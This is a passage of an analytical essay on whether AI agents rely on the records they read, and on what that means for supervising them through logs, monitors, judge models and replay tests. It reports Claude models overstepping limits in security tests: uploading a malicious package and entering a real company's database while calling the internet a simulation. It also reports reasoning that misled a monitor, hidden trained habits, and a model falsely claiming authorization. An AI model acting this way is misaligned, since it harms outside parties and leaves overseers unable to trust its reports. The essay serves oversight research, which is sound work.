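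A developer who only wants to catch bad images may not need to train the model. A separate program that checks whether the image matches the question reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirages to 6.0%, the same rate as one of the trained models, and refused slightly fewer valid inputs. The trained model answered 45% of the valid questions correctly, compared with 38% for the original model with the filter, because a filter can't improve the model's answers. Prompting the original model to classify the image before answering reduced mirages to 0.8%, but the model then refused more of the valid inputs (71%).

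Ye and colleagues have the clearest evidence that training taught a model to read the right image, because they tested with minimal pairs and repeated the training with gray images. PAPO and MIRL rely mostly on benchmark accuracy, which can also rise when a model learns to reason better from text. Their comparisons with ordinary training are useful, but they don't show how much of the extra accuracy came from using the image. Testing a PAPO-trained model on minimal pairs would help measure that.

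Ye and colleagues suggest building similar tasks for agents, in which the result of a tool call determines the right answer. A search agent could be trained on questions whose answers depend on which page it retrieves. The loss of accuracy on SQuAD suggests that the training should also include pages that match the agent's memory, so that it doesn't learn to reject an answer just because it already knew it.

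## What does this mean for overseeing agents?

People who supervise agents often work from a log, which lists each tool call, its result, and what the agent wrote and did next. If a log shows that an agent opened a customer's account, found a duplicate charge and refunded it, a supervisor will probably conclude that the duplicate charge was the reason for the refund. That conclusion is wrong if the agent would have issued the refund whatever the account showed, but the log would look the same either way.

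An agent that gives too little weight to what it reads may also give too little weight to attempts to correct it. Warnings and error messages reach the agent as text in its input, just as search results and records do.

### What a log leaves out

Lin and colleagues score agents entirely from logs of their tool calls and the results, but acknowledge that this evidence shows only what information an agent had, not what it relied on. Reading the agent's written reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because models sometimes write reasoning that has no effect on their answers.

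It is less clear how often an agent would have acted the same way without the record. Tests that withheld records (Lin and colleagues, using simulated tasks) and tests that altered facts (Cheng and colleagues, using small models) both suggest that records usually make some difference, though not always enough to stop an unsupported action. A log entry showing that an agent read a record is therefore some evidence that the record mattered, but the strength of that evidence depends on the agent and the task.

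The claim about warnings has had fewer tests. Lin and colleagues tried a general warning in only 43 simulated cases, and it had no clear effect. The best evidence from large commercial models comes from a set of accidents at Anthropic.

### The Anthropic incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to find secret information on a fictional company's machine. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

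In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout the incident, the model mostly described the internet as a simulation in its reasoning.

To test whether the model could have recognized that the system was real, the researchers showed each tool result from the log to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the surrounding conversation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly said this for only 1% of its actions. It treated the result as part of the simulation for 72% and did not address the question for 27%.

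This comparison probably overstates the bias. The fresh copies had not read a prompt ruling out internet access, and the researchers asked them directly whether each result looked real. A second model, used only inside Anthropic, allows a somewhat fairer comparison because it spent part of its run investigating whether the internet was real. It interpreted 31% of the evidence from that period as signs of a real system, compared with 66% for a fresh copy.

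The researchers also replayed the Mythos 5 log from the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, after adding evidence that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it took actions outside its test environment about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the evidence was affecting the model's actions.

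Blunter messages worked better. When a tool result stated outright that a machine was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. When the input ended with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time. It stopped 55% of the time if it had taken one turn since the reminder, 40% if it had taken three, and never without a reminder. The other two incidents that Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern.

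Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that it had reached a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Adding a registration record for an established business barely changed how often it engaged with the company's system (67%, compared with 69% without it), which makes sense, since the model already accepted that the company was real. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a note from the operator cut it to zero.

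These models did respond to warnings, so the strongest version of the worry is wrong. But their response depended on how explicit the warning was and, in the reminder test, how recently it had appeared. The replays also come from a handful of logs, all from security tests where the task was to break into something.

### Is this the same fault?

The models described in earlier sections mostly relied on stored knowledge. In these incidents, a statement in the prompt conflicted with what the models later observed. The statement was false, but a model should normally give such statements considerable weight. Mythos 5 noticed the signs that the internet was real but explained them away, for example by calling its surroundings a very elaborate simulation. The closest match to the earlier failures is the replay in which stronger evidence didn't change the model's actions.

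The assessment does not show that training caused the fault. Anthropic looked for a cause and found no single one. Milder forms of biased reasoning, such as arguing that the rules technically allowed a shortcut, appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of reinforcement learning episodes across five models. If the rewards were strengthening the habit, one would expect it to become more common as training went on, but it did not.

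Anthropic does suggest that training might contribute, because many training environments are simulations and a model may learn to assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure. This remains a hypothesis, but it fits the earlier argument about what training permits, since a model that has only ever acted in simulations is not penalized for dismissing signs that its surroundings are real. In only about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behavior on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, and it was right that they were simulated.

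There is better evidence that training can reduce the fault. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. In some of these, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only for accepting that. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the midway copy averaged 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the copy with the extra tasks 2.8. The score fell even without the extra tasks, so there is no sign that later training made the bias worse. The comparison suggests that the choice of tasks affects how much bias remains, but it used only 12 simulated scenarios and a model did the scoring.

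### When investigators trust the stated reason

Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It attributed the attacks to the models' belief that their targets were simulated, because the models had said so repeatedly in their logged reasoning. In September, after running the replays, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

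The stated reasons also misled an automated monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors, a Claude model that reviews logs after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning convinced it that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and results, it flagged about 50%. But the monitor caught the internal model's incident only because that model had written down the harm it was causing, and the monitor flagged nothing when given only the actions. Reviewing each log with and without the reasoning would have caught both cases.

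Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how a model reaches its answers. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening. One of its tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any steps. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For models tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes. These figures don't measure how often a model leaves out steps in ordinary use.

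### Models as reviewers

Nobody can read every log, so companies increasingly use models to review other models' work. A reviewing model also has to weigh its evidence, such as a log or a reference answer, against what it already knows.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) had GPT-4o judge whether free-text answers matched a reference answer. One question was whether someone can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The model under test had read a deliberately absurd passage recommending sandpaper and motor oil, and it repeated the passage, including the statement that most toothaches need no dentist. GPT-4o marked this wrong because the advice was dangerous, although its task was only to compare the answer with the reference. Over 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human judges was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, while the humans'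 agreement with one another was 0.90. The sample was small, and the researchers traced the disagreements to stored knowledge only by reading individual cases.

A larger test supports that explanation. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and checked whether 13 models still graded by the reference they received. The table shows how often four of them graded correctly on a set of science questions.

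| Judge | Original reference | Randomly chosen wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |

The drop almost disappeared when the new reference matched the judge's own answer, so the judges could follow the instructions and failed mainly when the reference contradicted their memory. Many of the random replacements were absurd, which made the contradiction unusually strong. With plausible wrong answers as references, GPT-4o still graded 77.1% correctly.

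*Task Matters* suggests that the bias may get worse in stronger models, but GPT-5's results suggest the opposite. Supervisors who use older or smaller judges should be most careful when a record is surprising. For example, if a company changed its refund limit last week, a judge that remembers the old limit may mark a correct refund as a mistake.

Models that investigate other models have a related problem. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden habits, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests, and to deny them. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then tried to identify each habit and succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation.

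Giving the agent better tools often did not help. One tool makes the model under investigation continue raw text, which can reveal what it learned in training. Having this tool did not improve the agent's success rate, and the agent never used it in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When a second model wrote many varied inputs for the tool and returned all the results, the success rate rose to 58.0%.

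The agent also misread direct evidence. One target had learned to become more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In other runs, the agent trusted its evidence too much. A tool meant to make targets more honest led them to confess to faults they did not have. The agent pursued these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

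Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and the hidden habits were artificial, so these rates may not apply to stronger auditors or to habits that arise naturally. Still, the difference the second model made suggests that developers should not let an auditing agent decide whether to use an important tool.

### Replaying logged decisions

Supervisors can apply a counterfactual-input test to an agent's past decisions. They choose logged decisions that should have depended on a particular record and change one fact in that record so that the right action reverses. They then rerun the agent from just before it read the record, because its later notes may repeat the original fact. They use simulated tools so that the rerun has no real effects.

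In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the opening steps of 53 simulated customer-service tasks, changed a single tool result, and measured which action Qwen3-8B then gave the highest probability. The most likely action changed in 15 of 22 cases when an error message replaced the result, in 6 of 20 when the order status was false, and in none of 16 when the payment identifier was false.

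These figures are not failure rates, because a false payment identifier need not change what the agent should do next. They also exclude cases where the model was almost certain of its next action before the record was changed. A supervisor should include these cases, since an agent that is already certain may be the least likely to respond to a changed record.

Replays can also show that a good outcome was partly luck. In the Anthropic incident involving the internal model, the model recognized that its target was a real company and called off its attack. When the researchers replayed the log from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

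### What 60 reversals out of 100 would mean

Suppose a supervisor draws 100 refund decisions at random from an agent's logs. In each, the agent read the account and issued a refund. The supervisor changes each account so that the refund is no longer allowed and replays the decision. The agent now withholds the refund in 60 cases. A 95% interval for the true rate is approximately

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) = 0.60 ± 0.096

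or roughly 50% to 70%.

The supervisor can conclude that the agent often grants a refund when the account rules it out, probably in 30% to 50% of decisions like these. This justifies requiring human approval for refunds, whatever the cause. It also means that a log entry reading "account checked" is not enough evidence that a refund was justified.

In the other 40 cases, the agent may have ignored the account, but it may also have misread the changed record, or noticed that it conflicted with something else in the log and had good reason to distrust it. Some of the 60 reversals may have happened without the change, because agents vary from run to run, so the supervisor should also replay the decisions with the accounts unchanged. If the agent still withholds 10 of those 100 refunds, the change made a difference of about 50 percentage points. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as the customer's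 phone number, would show whether the agent also reacts to edits that shouldn't matter.

The replay tests how the agent responds to a different account, so all 100 original refunds could still have been correct. The interval covers only sampling uncertainty and assumes that the decisions are independent. It does not apply to other kinds of record or to a later version of the agent. Even if the agent had withheld all 100 refunds, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

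### Missing records and ways to stop

Supervisors can use replays to find failures after they happen, but they can also make some failures less likely. Tools should return an explicit error when data is missing, because the model that invented values after vague failures never did so after a clear error. The agent may still discount an error message, so a separate program should block any consequential action until the required records have arrived.

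Such a check could work like the program Lin and colleagues use to score agents, which ties each fact to the item it describes. Reading $49.99 on one charge, for example, does not count as establishing the amount of another. Running this check before the agent acts would ensure that the evidence existed and supported the action, though it would not reveal what the agent relied on. Someone has to list the required facts in advance, which is easy for refunds and much harder for open-ended work.

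Agents also need a way to report that evidence is absent. In one test, requiring a line that states whether retrieval succeeded nearly eliminated invented values, and training can teach models to decline. The Anthropic incidents show the value of letting an agent stop. The internal model began to stray after its assigned target shut down. When the researchers replayed that moment and told the model it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it always ended the task within four turns. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an impossible task, but the command to do so did not work.

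An agent's report about its evidence can also be wrong, and it can change with the wording of the question. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it had authorization to access the real company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's system, it always admitted that it had none. Supervisors should therefore require an agent to name the record that supports each action, and use a program to check that the record is in the log.
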